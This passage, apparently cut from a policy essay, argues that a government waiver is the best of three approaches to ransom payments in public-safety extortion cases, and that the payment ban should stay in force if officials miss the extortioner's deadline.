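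The waiver seems the best of the three for threats to the public, mainly because an absolute ban is least believable when the danger is greatest, and a private company has too little at stake in the worst case. To work, the waiver would need officials who had practised using it. If they missed the thief's deadline, the ban should stay in force, so that extortionists could not get a payment approved by giving the government too little time to refuse.
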